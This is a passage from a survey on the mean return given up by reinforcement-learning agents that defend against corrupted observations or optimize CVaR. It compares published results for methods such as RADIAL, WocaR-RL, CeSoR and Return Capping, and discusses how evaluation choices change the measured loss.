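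*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces RADIAL, a training method that penalizes harmful changes in action more than harmless ones. RADIAL calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted false states. For continuous control, it computes the training loss as if good actions had their lowest possible probability and bad actions their highest. In games with a few discrete actions, the penalty for letting an attacker swap two actions grows with the difference in their value. RADIAL can still lower nominal return, because giving weight to the adversarial loss leaves less for the ordinary loss.

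Keeping actions similar may not be enough if the policy runs close to danger. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes next to a bomb. A tiny error on that route is fatal. Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second critic to estimate the return under attack:

worst value of (s, a) = reward + γ × min over a′ of the worst value of (s′, a′),

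where s′ is the next state and a′ is any action that a false observation could induce there. The policy then favors actions with high values from both critics. WocaR-RL also includes an SA-Reg penalty, with more weight on states where a wrong action is expensive.

Taking the safe route lowers nominal return whenever that route is longer. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because the network bounds include some actions that no permitted observation would produce. The policy may therefore avoid a route that no attacker could make dangerous.

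### Training against a learned attacker

The other family trains the agent on corrupted observations. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version in which a gradient-based attack corrupted half of the training steps. Hopper's nominal return fell from 3,168 to 174 and Walker's from 4,620 to −11, and both agents also did worse under attack than ordinarily trained agents. The loss evidently came from failed optimization, since the agents had not learned the task.

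Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) alternates between training the agent and training an attacker that corrupts its observations. RARL also uses a learned attacker, but that one pushes the agent's body. PA-ATLA works like ATLA with a more efficient attacker. Both ATLA and PA-ATLA can lower nominal return because the agent gets less practice with accurate observations and may adapt to one particular opponent. Liang and colleagues found that a PA-ATLA Walker learned to jump on one leg, which they suspect is overfitting to its attacker. Their WocaR-RL Walker lowered its body instead.

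Training the attacker also uses simulated steps. When Liang and colleagues trained ATLA and PA-ATLA for 5 million steps, nominal returns on Walker were 14% and 7% below that of an ordinary agent trained for 2 million. When every method was trained for 2 million steps, the losses were 40% and 32%. On HalfCheetah, the shorter training raised the losses from 13% and 12% to 32% and 29%. Much of the loss at equal training length therefore comes from unfinished learning, which more computing can reduce.

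### Scores from 2020 to 2022

The table gives the results from the three papers on penalties. SA-DDPG and SA-PPO are DDPG and PPO with SA-Reg added. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The SA-DDPG and SA-PPO rows use the version of SA-Reg that calculates network bounds. Attacked returns are the lowest over several kinds of attack, except in the RADIAL rows, which use a single attack that maximizes the change in action. Each pair gives the ordinary agent first and the defended one second. A negative loss means that the defended agent scored higher than the ordinary one when neither was attacked.

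| Method and task | Nominal return | Nominal loss | Attacked return | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3,168 / 3,704 | −17% | 733 / 1,224 | 491 |
| SA-PPO, Walker | 4,620 / 4,487 | 3% | 914 / 2,076 | 1,162 |
| SA-PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 / 6,401 | −21% | 884 / 4,690 | 3,806 |
| SA-DDPG, Ant | 1,487 / 2,254 | −52% | 142 / 1,820 | 1,678 |
| SA-DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 / 3,128 | 5% | 606 / 1,202 | 596 |
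| SA-DDPG, Pendulum | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0% | 92 / 1,000 | 908 |
| SA-DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 / −5.2 | 20% | −27.9 / −12.4 | 15.4 |
| SA-DDPG, Walker | 1,870 / 4,540 | −143% | 790 / 1,986 | 1,196 |
| RADIAL, Walker | 3,635 / 5,252 | −44% | 1,283 / 4,475 | 3,192 |
| RADIAL, Hopper | 2,741 / 3,738 | −36% | 1,524 / 3,252 | 1,728 |
| RADIAL, HalfCheetah | 5,566 / 4,724 | 15% | 1,484 / 4,009 | 2,525 |
| WocaR-RL, HalfCheetah | 7,117 / 6,032 | 15% | −660 / 4,269 | 4,929 |
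| WocaR-RL, Hopper | 3,167 / 3,616 | −14% | 160 / 2,390 | 2,230 |
| WocaR-RL, Walker | 4,472 / 4,156 | 7% | 804 / 2,722 | 1,918 |
| WocaR-RL, Ant | 5,687 / 5,596 | 2% | −2,580 / 3,164 | 5,744 |

In the seven rows with a positive loss, the break-even frequency ranges from about 2% for WocaR-RL on Ant to 25% for RADIAL on HalfCheetah. These frequencies are low compared with those in the changed-physics benchmarks. But in a bad episode here, every observation is corrupted by an attack built for that particular policy, and few robots will face that in a quarter of their episodes.

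Defended agents scored higher without attack in another seven rows. Zhang and colleagues observed this mainly on bodies with many measurements, such as Humanoid with 376, and suggest that a robust objective can help even without an adversary. The introduction's inequality implies that the ordinary agents in these rows fell short of the optimum. The 143% gain on Walker is probably due mainly to a weak baseline, since ordinary DDPG scored only 1,870 on that task while ordinary PPO scored 4,620.

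A stronger baseline can also make the measured loss larger. Oikarinen and colleagues report a nominal return of 4,724 for RADIAL's HalfCheetah agent, and so do Liang and colleagues. The ordinary agent scored 5,566 in the first study and 7,117 in the second, so RADIAL's loss is 15% against the first baseline and 34% against the second.

### Weak attacks and unfamiliar levels

The HalfCheetah row for RADIAL uses ε = 0.15. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried weaker attacks, and there the ordinary agent did better than both defended ones:

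| Bound ε | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,566 | 4,175 | 4,724 |
| 0.0375 | 5,518 | 4,169 | 4,630 |
| 0.075 | 5,179 | 4,179 | 4,480 |
| 0.15 | 1,484 | 4,173 | 4,009 |

The protection gain is negative up to ε = 0.075, so neither defense would be justified however often such attacks occurred. SA-PPO's return barely changes over the whole range, but it starts 25% lower. These results cover only one type of attack. At ε = 0.15, that type reduced the return of Liang and colleagues' ordinary HalfCheetah controller to 1,836, while a learned attacker reduced it to −660. A learned attacker might therefore reduce the return substantially at 0.075 too.

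Similarly, in the video game BankHeist, an ordinary agent trained with A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm, scored 1,109 points without an attack and 1,102 under attack at ε = 1/255, where the RADIAL version scored 975. At 3/255, the ordinary agent dropped to 534 and the RADIAL agent scored 949. Oikarinen and colleagues think the ordinary agent withstood small attacks because its network has layers that absorb small pixel changes and because A3C's training is more random. An ordinary DQN agent, which learns a value for each discrete action, scored only about 30 at 1/255.

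Their tests on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, show that the nominal loss can also depend on which levels are used to measure it. On the 200 training levels, RADIAL lowered the undisturbed score by 7% in Fruitbot, 14% in Coinrun and 24% in Jumper. On the full range of levels, most of them new to the agent, the first two losses disappeared and Jumper's shrank to 9%. The defended agents probably lost some memorized detail of the training levels that doesn't help on other levels.

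### Learning the weight of the penalty

Designers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the best. Andam and colleagues let the algorithm adjust it during training. They restate the problem as a constraint:

maximize nominal return, subject to: nominal return − attacked return ≤ tolerance × |nominal return|.

The weight λ becomes a Lagrange multiplier that penalizes violations of the constraint. It rises when the estimated gap exceeds the tolerance and falls when the gap is within it. Calculating the true gap at every update would take too much computation, so RaC-SA uses an upper bound based on SA-Reg, and RaC-Radial uses one that combines the RADIAL and SA-Reg penalties. A third version, RaC-Mono, instead requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next.

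For each method and task, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers with different settings and ran each for 1,000 episodes, which took about 33,000 processor-hours in all. The table gives nominal return, then the lowest return across three families of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
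| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL without SA-Reg | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Learning the weight clearly helped SA-Reg on HalfCheetah, where both nominal return and return under attack rose. On Walker, it lowered nominal return by 6% and raised return under attack by 3,465. On Hopper, it lowered nominal return by 36% without improving return under attack.

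The comparison includes no undefended agent, so C can't be calculated directly. The nearest substitute is the agent with the highest nominal return on each task. Compared with that agent, the most attack-resistant agent loses 13% of nominal return on Walker, 16% on HalfCheetah and 26% on Hopper. The break-even frequencies are 15%, 46% and 72%, respectively. Hopper's is high because the best defense adds only 359 to the return under attack. The true losses are probably larger, since a well-trained undefended agent might score higher still.

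Setting the tolerance does not reliably limit how much return an attacker can take. RaC-SA's Hopper agent, trained with a tolerance of 20%, lost 53% under the strongest attack, while its HalfCheetah agent, trained with a tolerance of 50%, lost 4%. The training procedure omits some terms of the theoretical bound and estimates others from recent data, so it cannot guarantee that the constraint holds. Tightening the tolerance can also make an agent perform worse under attack. In tests with one family of attacks, reducing it from 20% to 10% cut RaC-Radial's attacked return on HalfCheetah from 4,680 to 888.

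### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

A related problem in attack-based training is choosing the attack strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from heavily corrupted observations on open ground, but the same corruption makes crossing the bridge impossible, so the agent learns nothing about the other side.

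Their solution is to vary the attack's strength from state to state. In each state, the attack must be weak enough that a well-adapted policy could still recover a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and nominal values. If a state is worth 100 without attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 requires that such a policy could still earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

The choice of α also determines which trades the agent accepts. In their analysis of small exact problems, the agent switches to a safer action roughly when

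worst-case gain > α/(1 − α) × nominal loss.

Rearranging gives C/(C + G) < 1 − α, which is the break-even rule from the introduction with p = 1 − α. Training with α = 0.6 is therefore roughly equivalent to assuming the worst case occurs 40% of the time.

For neural networks, a learned critic estimates the return at each attack strength, and the attacker usually stays within the strongest level that the constraint allows. Schott and colleagues took a trained HalfCheetah agent and continued its training for 30 million steps. Agents trained against one fixed strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, but adaptive attacks with α = 0.6 led to higher returns at every strength tested, including zero. These results come from three training seeds on one simulated robot, and HalfCheetah already withstands small attacks unusually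 well. Continuing the original agent's training without attacks for another 30 million steps would show how much training with adaptive attacks still reduces nominal return.

### Random sensor noise

Ordinary sensor errors are not deliberate. Liang and colleagues also tested random errors, using the same ε as for the deliberate attacks.

| Task | Ordinary, no noise | Ordinary, random noise | Ordinary, strongest attack | WocaR-RL, random noise |
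|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 5,969 |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 160 | 3,633 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 804 | 4,244 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −2,580 | 5,558 |

Random noise cut the ordinary agents' return by 7% to 34%, while the strongest attack cut it by at least 82%. Random errors change direction from step to step and partly cancel, whereas an attacker can keep pushing the body towards a fall. Zhang and colleagues found smaller losses from random noise in their ordinary agents, 8% on Hopper and 3% on Walker, and the return on Humanoid rose.

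The return under a truly optimal attack is a lower limit on the return under any noise within ε, but a poor predictor of it. A defense can raise that limit and still do worse than an ordinary agent under random noise. In Liang and colleagues' test on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO scored 3,619 under random noise and the ordinary agent scored 5,486, although SA-PPO did far better under the strongest attack. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Walker, the two were practically equal under random noise, at 4,475 for SA-PPO and 4,480 for the ordinary agent.

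Noise is also more frequent than attacks. Most sensors are noisy in every episode, so p is close to 1 and the size of the errors matters more than their frequency. If real errors were as large as those in the table, WocaR-RL would be the better choice on all four bodies. If they were much smaller, the ordinary agent would probably keep most of its nominal advantage on HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant.

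Real sensor errors can also be correlated from step to step. A badly calibrated sensor keeps erring in the same direction, so its errors don't cancel, and it may do more damage than random noise of the same size. A failed sensor can produce errors larger than ε, and then even the worst-case limit no longer applies. Replaying error records from real sensors in the simulator would test both cases without an attacker.

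## Mean return given up by risk-averse learning agents

Even with a correct model and accurate sensors, a controller can perform badly in some episodes by chance. A risk-averse agent trades some mean return for better results in those episodes. Experimenters usually train and test such agents under the same model, so the loss in mean return is C.

### Measuring the unlucky episodes

The usual measure is CVaR at a level α, the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

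CVaR_α = (1/α) × the integral of q_β from β = 0 to α,

where q_β is the β-quantile, the return that separates the worst fraction β of episodes from the others. When returns vary continuously, CVaR is simply the expected return given that the return is at or below q_α.

Suppose a short route returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05. Its mean return is 7. The worst 10% of episodes consist of the 5% that return −50 and another 5% that return 10, so its CVaR at 10%, the average return of those episodes, is −20. A safe route always returns 5, so its mean and CVaR are both 5. Choosing the safe route lowers the mean by 2 and raises the CVaR by 25.

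The mean of 7 already includes accidents at their modeled frequency, so the break-even frequency from the introduction doesn't apply here. An agent that maximizes only total return should take the short route. If it instead maximizes a weighted average of mean and CVaR, it should take the safe route once the weight on CVaR exceeds 2/(2 + 25), or about 7%.

The safe route also has the higher mean return if the model understates the accident probability by enough. With accident probability q, the short route's mean is 10 − 60q, which is below the safe route's 5 when q exceeds 8.3%. Maximizing CVaR gives some protection against such errors. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is equivalent to solving a robust problem. In that problem, an adversary can multiply the modeled probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. At α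 = 10% it can raise the accident probability from 5% to 50%, which lowers the short route's mean to −20, the same as its CVaR.

### How a CVaR policy gradient learns

An ordinary policy gradient runs a batch of episodes and makes the actions in high-return episodes more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a version for CVaR. It sorts the N returns in a batch, takes the return at position αN as an estimate q̂ of the quantile, and discards every episode above it. Each remaining episode contributes

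(R − q̂) × gradient of the log-probability of its actions.

Since R − q̂ is never positive, the update makes the actions in these episodes less likely, most strongly where the return was lowest.

Subtracting q̂ is essential. In an example from Tamar and colleagues, returns are normally distributed around a mean θ that the agent controls directly, and the true gradient at α = 50% is 1. Without the subtraction, the estimate is about 1 − 0.8θ (their appendix has a plus sign by mistake), so when θ is above 1.25 the agent learns to make its returns worse.

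The method wastes most of its data. With 400 episodes per batch, an agent learns from only 20 at α = 5% and 4 at α = 1%. It can also miss successful behavior altogether, because it discards high-return episodes whether they came from good luck or good decisions. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

Learning can even stop completely. Suppose more than a fraction α of episodes tie for the lowest return. Then q̂ usually equals that return, every remaining episode has R − q̂ = 0, and the policy doesn't change. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of episodes tie, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

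n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With N = 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

A risk-averse agent can lose more mean return than its objective requires if training fails, as can happen with other robust methods. The required loss is the difference in mean return between the risk-neutral optimum and the CVaR optimum, which is 2 in the two-route example. Training failure is easy to recognize when another agent has both a higher mean return and a higher CVaR.

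### Tetris

Tamar and colleagues tested their gradient method on Tetris, where clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. This scoring rewards a player for building a deep well and filling it in one move, which risks overfilling the board. The risk-neutral and CVaR agents started from the same partly trained policy. The CVaR agent used α = 5% and played 1,000 games per update, so it learned from only the 50 lowest-scoring games each time.

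The CVaR agent ended with a lower mean score and a higher CVaR, which Tamar and colleagues plot without listing the values. The learned policies differ most on deep wells, which the CVaR agent avoids more strongly. The objective seems to require this loss, since the agent gave up a profitable but risky tactic.

In a second test at α = 1%, only two of the 200 games in each update counted. Tamar and colleagues then changed the simulator to produce bad games more often and weighted the games to correct for this. The agent converged more than twice as fast.

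### A maze with a guard

Greenberg and colleagues built a maze in which the standard method fails. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points averaging 32. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the loss from the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher mean return, but the long path has the higher CVaR at 5%.

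| Agent | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The standard agent learned to avoid the guard by never reaching the target. Early in training, up to half of its episodes reached the target by the long path, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all returned −32, and the gradient vanished. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy didn't help, because that policy already preferred the short path. An agent that learned the whole distribution of returns and maximized its CVaR also ended at −32 on both measures, so the problem isn't limited to policy gradients.

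CeSoR, the method Greenberg and colleagues propose, makes two changes to training. First, it starts with α = 100%, which is ordinary risk-neutral learning, and gradually lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training, so the agent learns from successful episodes early on. Second, a sampler learns which conditions lead to low returns, such as a guard who appears often or imposes a large penalty, and produces them more often. The agent learned the short path when trained with only the gradual schedule. When it was trained with only the sampler, it failed to learn from successful episodes, as the standard agent had.

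The standard risk-averse agent gave up 36 points of mean return and CeSoR gave up 2, so about 34 of the 36 came from failed training. On a weighted average of mean return and CVaR, the standard agent scores higher than the risk-neutral one only when CVaR has more than 54% of the weight, while CeSoR does so above about 3%. The long path would also have the higher mean return if the guard appeared in more than about 26% of episodes, so a designer unsure of the assumed 20% might well choose it for that reason alone.

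CeSoR does require control over the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator and often difficult elsewhere.

### Servers and a lead car

In a second benchmark, the agent of Greenberg and colleagues runs between three and ten computer servers for an hour at a time. Its reward falls with each server it runs and with the time users wait. A sudden peak doubles the request rate about once every 72 hours, and new servers take two minutes to start. The agent is trained to maximize CVaR at 1%, the mean return over the worst 1% of episodes.

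CeSoR's mean cost was 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's, but its CVaR cost was 44% lower. Compared with the standard CVaR agent, its mean cost was 33% lower and its CVaR cost was 17% lower. These percentages imply that the standard agent's mean cost was about 60% above the risk-neutral agent's. Optimizing CVaR can't have required most of that increase, since CeSoR did better than the standard agent on both measures.

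The difference shows in how many servers each agent runs. The risk-neutral agent normally runs four and adds more during a peak. CeSoR also adds servers during a peak but normally runs five. The standard CVaR agent runs eight at all times, which protects against peaks but means paying for idle machines in the other 71 hours.

The third benchmark is a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic lead car as closely as it safely can. The lead car brakes hard with probability 0.2% at each of 20 decisions per episode, so about 4% of episodes include hard braking. CeSoR lowered the CVaR cost at 1% by 28% compared with the other two agents. It kept a longer distance than the risk-neutral agent and avoided that agent's rare collisions. The standard CVaR agent kept an even longer distance but still had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. Greenberg and colleagues plot the mean returns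 but don't list them, so there is no published number for the loss in this game.

### A car with a speed limit

Return lost because of the risk-averse objective is easiest to separate from return lost to failed training when the task is simple enough to solve by hand. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) includes such a task, in which a car on a straight track starts from rest and must reach a goal quickly. Each step subtracts 10 from the return, reaching the goal adds 370, and each step above the speed limit has a 20% chance of subtracting another 25.

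| Agent | Mean | CVaR at 10% | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, risk-neutral | 79.8 | 15.6 | 24 |
| WCPG, risk-averse | 79.8 | 15.8 | 24 |
| RAAC, risk-averse | 48.0 | 48.0 | 33 |

RAAC, the paper's own method, learns the full distribution of returns and maximizes the average of its lowest quantiles. It stayed under the speed limit, losing 32 points of mean return and gaining 32 in CVaR relative to the risk-neutral agent. WCPG assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, so it underestimated the danger of speeding and drove at full throttle like the risk-neutral agent. It lost no mean return because it had not become risk-averse.

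The car's equations show that RAAC gave up more mean return than its objective required. At full throttle the car arrives in 23 steps, 12 of which begin above the speed limit. The mean return is therefore 370 − 230 − 60 = 80, which matches that of the trained risk-neutral agent. A car that accelerates to exactly the limit and stays there arrives in 30 steps and always gets a return of 70, so the optimal CVaR is at least 70. Because a policy's mean is never below its CVaR, the objective accounts for at most 10 points of RAAC's loss, and the other 22 came from imperfect training.

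### Locomotion learned from recordings

Armengol Urpí and colleagues also trained agents on recorded runs of HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper, with no practice in the simulator. They added random penalties, such as a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step in which HalfCheetah runs too fast. The extended method, O-RAAC, adds a network that imitates the recorded actions and lets the risk-averse part adjust those actions only within limits.

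The table compares O-RAAC, trained at two risk levels, with O-D4PG or BEAR, whichever of these two risk-neutral methods had the higher mean return. Each cell gives mean return, then CVaR at 10%. "Medium" and "expert" describe the skill of the policy that produced the recordings.

| Task | Best risk-neutral | O-RAAC, α = 10% | O-RAAC, α = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 341 / 66 | 331 / 214 | 317 / 252 |
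| Walker, medium | 1,318 / 517 | 1,282 / 751 | 1,257 / 497 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,575 / 1,252 | 1,482 / 1,416 | 1,337 / 1,108 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 1,010 / 556 | 1,180 / 595 | 1,185 / 695 |
| Walker, expert | 1,870 / 773 | 2,006 / 1,172 | 1,758 / 670 |
| Hopper, expert | 1,180 / 852 | 1,385 / 980 | 1,304 / 730 |

On the medium recordings, the agent trained at 10% lost between 3% and 6% of mean return. Only the loss on Hopper, 93, is large compared with the reported spreads. O-RAAC becomes the better choice once the weight on CVaR passes 6% for HalfCheetah, 13% for Walker and 36% for Hopper.

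On the expert recordings, the risk-averse agent had the higher mean return on all three bodies, so the risk-neutral agents were well short of their optimum. This is partly because risk-averse agents fall less often and so collect reward for longer. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also argue that risk aversion helps when the recordings cover few situations. On Hopper, O-D4PG moved away from the risky angles in the data but overshot into risky angles on the other side, where it had too little data to estimate returns well.

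The measured loss also depends heavily on the baseline. On Walker's medium recordings, O-RAAC's mean return was 36 points lower than BEAR's but 974 points higher than that of O-D4PG, its closest risk-neutral equivalent, which averaged only 308.

### Capping the returns

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode in the batch but replace each return above a cap with the cap itself, then maximize the mean. If the cap equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, any policy that maximizes the capped mean also maximizes CVaR.

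The proof splits the episodes into the worst fraction α and the rest. The worst fraction adds at most α times the best possible CVaR to the capped mean, and the rest add at most (1 − α) times the cap. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy with the same capped mean must reach them too. In the two-route example, the correct cap is 5. The short route's capped mean is then 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25, less than the safe route's 5, so the agent prefers the safe route. With a cap of 10, the means are again 7 for the short route and 5 for the safe one, so the agent takes the short route.

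The correct cap is unknown in advance, so Return Capping estimates it from the current policy's returns and keeps it from falling below a minimum. On a harder version of the guarded maze, all six training runs with Return Capping found the long path. A stronger version of the standard method, built on PPO, found it in two of six runs, and the original CVaR gradient never reached the target. On a simpler maze, Return Capping and the PPO version both found the long path, but Return Capping needed about half as many steps.

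Mead and colleagues report CVaR but no mean returns. For two tasks, the mean return an agent must give up to meet the objective can still be calculated from the task design. In the simpler maze, the long path takes 14 steps and the short one 6, and the random amount the guard adds or subtracts averages zero. Taking the long path therefore lowers mean return by 8 points, while raising CVaR at 20% from about −40 to −4. The agent should prefer the long path when the weight on CVaR exceeds 18%.

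In Mead and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, landing on the right adds 70 points on average, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 100. The worst 20% of that noise averages −140. Landing equally well on the left therefore gives up 70 in the mean and gains about 70 in CVaR, a much less attractive exchange. The PPO version of the standard method landed on the left, but it flew so cautiously that it gave up more than 70 points of mean return. Mead and colleagues used a trained risk-neutral policy to set the minimum cap for Return Capping, which then landed on the left without the extra caution.

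Better algorithms have therefore reduced the measured loss by removing training failure. They can't reduce the part that comes from the objective itself, since Return Capping has the same optimum as the standard method, and so does CeSoR once its schedule reaches the target α. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) also preserves the optimum. It adds the average of the return's quantiles below α to the objective, which equals CVaR. This helps because an agent can learn quantiles step by step from all its episodes, including the successful ones. Luo and Delage report substantial improvements over the standard gradient.

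More flexible policies might reduce even the loss of mean return that the risk-averse objective requires. Luo and Delage restrict their agent to policies that depend only on the current state. The best CVaR policy generally also depends on the reward collected so far, because an agent that has already collected a lot can take risks that would be unwise for one that has collected little.

### Changing the risk level

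The available choices determine how the demanded loss grows with caution. In the two-route example, the short route's CVaR is 10 − 3/α for any α above 5%, and it exceeds the safe route's 5 only when α is above 60%. The demanded loss is therefore zero above 60% and 2 at every level below it, so making the agent more cautious by lowering α from 10% to 1% does not increase the loss.

The change is more gradual in a betting game that Mead and colleagues use. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Betting everything each time gains 252 tokens on average, but the player goes broke in 74% of games. If the player must stake the same share of their tokens on every bet, and that share must be a multiple of one eighth, the best choices are as follows.

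| Risk level α | Best share | Mean gain | Mean gain given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | all | 252 | 0 |
| 50% | one half | 61 | 191 |
| 20% | one eighth | 9 | 244 |
| 10% | nothing | 0 | 252 |

Most of the loss has already occurred at α = 50%, a level few people would call extremely cautious. At α = 20%, staking a quarter of the tokens instead of an eighth lowers CVaR by less than 0.01 tokens and raises the mean gain from 9 to 21. An agent that maximizes CVaR alone would still stake an eighth, but giving the mean even a small weight would lead it to stake a quarter. A player who can adjust each stake to the current number of tokens also does much better. The best CVaR policy at α = 20% has a 20%-quantile gain of 16 tokens, compared with 6 for always staking a quarter.

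Raising α from 10% to 25% should usually recover some mean return, but the trained O-RAAC agents' mean fell in five of the six tasks and barely rose in the sixth. On both HalfCheetah tasks, the agent trained at 25% also had the higher CVaR at 10%, which would be impossible if both agents had reached their optimum. Some of these differences are within the spread between runs, but on Hopper's medium recordings the 25% agent's mean return was 145 points lower, far more than the spread. That agent also fell over sooner, after 419 steps on average instead of 499, so its lower mean probably reflects poorer balance more than lower risk aversion.

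## How evaluation practice changes the measured cost

Two research groups can test the same kind of defended agent and publish very different losses. RADIAL's measured loss on HalfCheetah more than doubled when it was compared with a stronger ordinary agent. Experimenters can also change the measured C or G through their choice of units, test conditions, attackers and number of training runs.

### Competitors and missing baselines

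Whether M2TD3 appears to lose performance on the suite's HalfCheetah task depends on the baseline. Its average return over the grid is 70% higher than that of TD3 trained on the reference body, but 35% lower than that of domain randomization and 53% lower than that of M2TD3 trained against a slow adversary. Zouitine and colleagues used the first comparison to conclude that M2TD3 preserves the average score, which is a conclusion about average-case return and not about C.

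A new defense can also look good because its competitors lack one of their usual parts. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, propose a defense against corrupted observations called Advis. It constructs the same worst-case version of the policy as RADIAL. It then estimates that version's return from ordinary training episodes, giving each episode the weight

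product over all steps of (worst-case probability of the action taken / its actual probability).

Suppose one ten-step episode returned 3,000 with a ratio of 0.9 at every step, and another returned 500 with a ratio of 1.1. Multiplying each episode's ratios gives weights of 0.35 and 2.59, so the weighted mean return is about 800, compared with an ordinary mean of 1,750. Training penalizes this gap without extra simulation or an additional network. Over long episodes the weights would shrink toward zero or become extremely large, so Advis uses short stretches of each episode and raises ε gradually.

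The table gives nominal return, then the lowest return under any of 2,328 learned attackers. ATLA appears as SA-ATLA to distinguish it from PA-ATLA.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three bodies, ahead of these two methods and of SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, but WocaR-RL ran without its usual SA-Reg penalty. In their work on learned penalty weights, Andam and colleagues tested WocaR-RL with the penalty against the same number of attackers. It kept slightly more return than Advis on HalfCheetah and about twice as much on Walker, and its nominal returns on both bodies were also slightly higher. Removing the penalty is a reasonable way to find out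 which component works, but a designer choosing a defense needs the comparison with the complete method, in which Advis leads only on Hopper.

This comparison also lacks an undefended agent's return. Advis's nominal return was 16% below the highest of any agent on HalfCheetah, 27% below on Hopper and 28% below on Walker. The break-even frequencies are 17%, 68% and 47%, respectively.

The comparison method's code may also differ from its published description. Andam and colleagues found an error in the original SA-Reg code that most later code inherited. One version of SA-Reg follows a gradient to search for the most harmful false observation. The gradient is zero at the true observation, so the search needs random noise to start, and the error made that noise far too small early in training. They also found that RADIAL's code used a different loss from the one in its paper. Nobody has measured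 how much these discrepancies changed the published scores.

### Rescaled scores

The suite's main tables don't show raw returns. For a method with return v, Zouitine and colleagues report

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|.

TD3 therefore scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task, so one unit equals the difference between their raw returns on that task. For worst-case return, the difference is 2,322.7 + 123.6 = 2,446 points on Ant and 273.6 − 69.3 = 204 points on Hopper.

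The rescaling can give a small loss a worse score than a large one. NR-MDP scores −2.22 on HumanoidStandup, where its worst-case return is 25% lower than TD3's, but only −0.31 on Hopper, where its worst-case return is 92% lower. Its average score over the five tasks is −0.58, and HumanoidStandup accounts for about three quarters of that.

The unit is itself an uncertain measurement. On HumanoidStandup it is 7,324 points, with a standard error of about 9,300 calculated from the spread over ten seeds. In a second experiment, M2TD3 could easily do worse than TD3 there, which would give it a score of −1.

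Average-case and worst-case scores also have different units, so a reader can't weigh them directly against each other. On Walker, one unit of the rescaled score is 1,346 points of average-case return but 2,100 points of worst-case return. M2TD3 overtakes domain randomization when the worst case gets 34% of the weight if the calculation uses rescaled scores, but 25% if it uses raw returns.

Dividing by an agent's own undisturbed return causes different problems. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested six trained agents on a spacecraft landing game and a highway driving game, in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense. They measured the area under the curve of return against attack strength, then divided it by the area for the same agent without attack or defense, so a score of 1 means no loss.

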